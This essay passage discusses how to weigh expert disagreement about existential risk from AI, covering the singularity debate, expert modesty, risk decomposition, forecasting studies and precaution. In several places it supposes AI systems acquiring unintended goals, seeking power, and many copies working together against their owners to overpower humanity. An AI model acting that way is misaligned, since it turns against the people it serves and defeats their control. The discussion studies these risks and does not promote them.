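Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Good ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved American drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer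 chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because research spending rose enormously, since each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

Whether this stops an intelligence explosion depends on whether the research needed for each advance grows faster than AI's capacity to do it. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, doublings will take longer and longer, but if each needs only one and a half times as much, they will get quicker. Thorstad has good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but much of it comes from fields where the researchers were human and their number grew slowly. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so past productivity is a less certain guide to what comes next.

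The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper says that doubts about the singularity hypothesis might naturally lead to doubts about AI risk. Doubts about the hypothesis should reduce confidence in stories of a sudden takeover. But some worried readers reply that AI could be dangerous without improving itself explosively. A million copies of a system only slightly more capable than a good engineer could do great harm if they worked together against their owners.

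### How the worried reply to the missing evidence

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty weakens the claims of both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They would answer that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify it first. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

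Officials also can't avoid forecasts by refusing to write them down. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, says that policy debates about AI already assume the risks are big enough to matter, though speakers seldom state their starting beliefs. A minister who ignores AI risk is also relying on a forecast, and giving it as a number would at least let others argue with it.

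Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an extinction risk, it may be too late. So the lack of past catastrophes offers little reassurance, though it is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk.

### Should outsiders move towards sceptical AI researchers?

In the same 2017 discussion, the philosopher John Halstead used AI risk to test Lewis's strong modesty. He noted that effective altruists disagreed with many AI researchers about the danger and had found the researchers' arguments very weak. Strong modesty seemed to require him to move further towards the researchers' view than those arguments justified. Halstead thought it more sensible to stop counting the researchers as his equals on this question.

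Lewis replied that people who disagree with their equals should lose confidence in their own arguments instead. He compared the alternative to the reasoning of a crank who thinks he has refuted a basic theorem and, when mathematicians disagree with him, concludes that they are all fools. Lewis admitted that it was hard to judge how much expertise AI researchers had on AI risk. But he was content to move towards the view of the sceptics among them, even if their arguments didn't warrant it, because following experts usually works better than following non-experts.

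Halstead answered that people's performance on a question must have some bearing on how much we trust them about it. If someone's mistake about one thing is a reason to trust them less about the next, it should also be a reason to trust them less about the first.

Lewis is right that disagreement alone is a bad reason to give anyone's view less weight. But ignorance of the arguments is a fair reason, and an outsider can check for it without first deciding who is right, as Field did in a survey of AI specialists. A sceptic who knows the case for AI risk well and rejects it deserves more weight than one who has never heard it. The same test applies to people who worry about AI risk but know little about machine learning.

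Another reader thought the two groups' probabilities weren't very different, and that AI researchers were just more willing to ignore anything with less than about a 10% chance. If so, the dispute was partly about how small a risk is worth acting on.

Someone who followed Lewis's advice in 2017 would have been slow to worry about AI, and would have become more worried as AI researchers did. Lewis accepts that modesty is slow, since new arguments take time to spread among experts, but he thinks the delay is worth it because mavericks are wrong more often than right. That may well be true across many questions, but it is less reassuring if the one correct warning people are slow to heed is about extinction.

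### When nobody is clearly the expert

In Lewis's example of the atomic bomb, an outsider had to choose between explosives specialists, who would have dismissed the idea, and physicists, who knew better. Lewis suggests that an outsider who can't tell which group's subject it is could ask whether members of one group talked to the other and changed their minds. If the groups never met, it may help to look at what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments, for instance, acted as though the physicists had a point.

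With AI, the first check slightly favours the people who are worried, since concern has spread among those who build it. But superforecasters barely changed their views after months of organised argument, and governments haven't clearly taken either side. The comparison with nuclear physics also makes the case for worry look stronger than it is, because nobody can calculate the chance that an AI will turn on its makers the way physicists could calculate the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits. An ordinary citizen in 1943 couldn't have used either check anyway, because the Manhattan Project was secret.

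If all such checks fail, Lewis offers "a counsel of despair". When able, informed people can't agree and nobody can tell which camp is closer to the truth, an outsider has little hope of doing better. Lewis allows that people may sometimes have to judge anyway, but he expects most attempts to fail. AI risk comes close to this description, as do cognitive islands, Nguyen's term for fields that outsiders can't test. But the difficulty of finding the answer isn't evidence for any particular answer, including a reassuring one.

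### Breaking the question into parts

Some parts of the question do have experts. Machine-learning researchers can study how often AI systems develop goals their makers didn't intend. Biologists and engineers know how hard it would be to kill everyone or disable a power grid, and political scientists know something about how governments respond to new dangers. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on a popular podcast, separates disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals, and finds that beliefs about causes matter most in disagreements about extinction risk. Disagreements about causes are easier to break into parts and investigate than differences in values.

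Suppose an outsider puts the chance of very capable AI this century at 80%, the chance that it then has dangerous goals at 20%, the chance that it could then overpower humanity at 50%, and the chance that people then fail to stop it at 50%. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 4%. Someone who halves the last three estimates gets 0.5%, so modest disagreements about individual steps can produce an eightfold disagreement about the overall risk.

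The method can also mislead. People easily forget that each figure has to assume the earlier steps have happened. An AI able to overpower humanity, for example, would be harder to stop. A single chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

### Keeping credences wide

Combining the experts' figures into one number can hide how little anyone knows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The plain average is about 10%, but averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, another standard method, gives about 1.7%. The choice of method changes the answer sixfold, and neither group believes either number. An outsider would describe their own position more honestly as somewhere between a fraction of 1% and 20%.

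In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to report ignorance separately. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you can be sure of a star on only one side in six, but up to four sides could have one. Lohn calls the first figure, 1/6, the *belief* in a star and the second, 4/6, its *plausibility*. The gap between them is what you don't know. A single probability, such as the 1/3 estimated from the sides you have seen, doesn't show that gap.

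For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert's probability of catastrophe is the share for divided by the sum of the shares for and against. An expert who assigns 0.05% to evidence for, 0.15% to evidence against and 99.8% to ignorance has a probability of 25%. One who assigns 0.05%, 49.95% and 50% has a probability of 0.1%. These probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as the two groups' did at the start of the institute's study, even though both experts see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against one.

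Lohn doesn't know whether the real participants thought this way, and evidence about their reasoning suggests that the groups disagreed about the case for catastrophe too. Different rules for combining such figures can also give different and sometimes paradoxical results. The proposal is still useful, since a minister should be able to tell whether an expert says 25% because the evidence is strong or because there is hardly any.

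### Having opponents look for facts that would move them

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the institute's smaller study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried specialists came through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and the wider effective altruism community. These are the groups' median answers:

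| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century, but they were four centuries apart on when it would take over from people. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out others. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

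Participants called the events that would change their minds *cruxes*. In one illustration, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25%, because anyone who expects to become less worried should be less worried now.

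The two groups mostly wanted different evidence, so findings that would change minds in one group might not do so in the other. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI do what its makers intend, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This is sensible if peers notice new evidence, but it also makes the members of each group less independent than their number suggests.

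The worried group moved slightly towards the sceptics, but argument may not have been the cause. Three of the six who became less worried gave growing attention to AI from the public and policymakers as the reason. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects can also end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

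The Forecasting Research Institute has since published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) and set up its regular panel on AI. In 2026 it asked the panel a question close to one of the old disagreements, whether society would respond in time. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the American or British government or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Most of the original study's short-term questions will also have answers by 2030. The answers will show which group understood the next few years better, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in that group's forecast for 2100.

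### What to believe and what to do

People can act against a danger they think unlikely, as most homeowners do when they insure against fire. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe whose losses would be a thousand times the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. If it cost fifty times as much, it would be worth taking only above 10%. Someone who puts the chance somewhere between 1% and 20% should therefore support the cheaper measure, but could reasonably be unsure about the more expensive one.

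Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned much like this. One considered even a 1% risk high, and another thought the policy response to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should be the same as for a 25% chance. Treating the two alike goes too far if the response requires large sacrifices, but it shows that people can disagree widely about the probability and still want some of the same precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader sensibly added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

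Unequal stakes don't justify every precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else. The value of a precaution also depends on how much it reduces the risk, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself. A pause might let a less careful developer take the lead. Cowen adds that a pause could delay cures for cancer and defences against other disasters. These losses are real, but unlike extinction, most of them are losses people could recover from.

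High stakes also make it dangerous to act alone. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%, even if all five mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, a company that is the only one willing to release a system should suspect that it has made a mistake, and so should a lone dissenter considering drastic action to stop the release.
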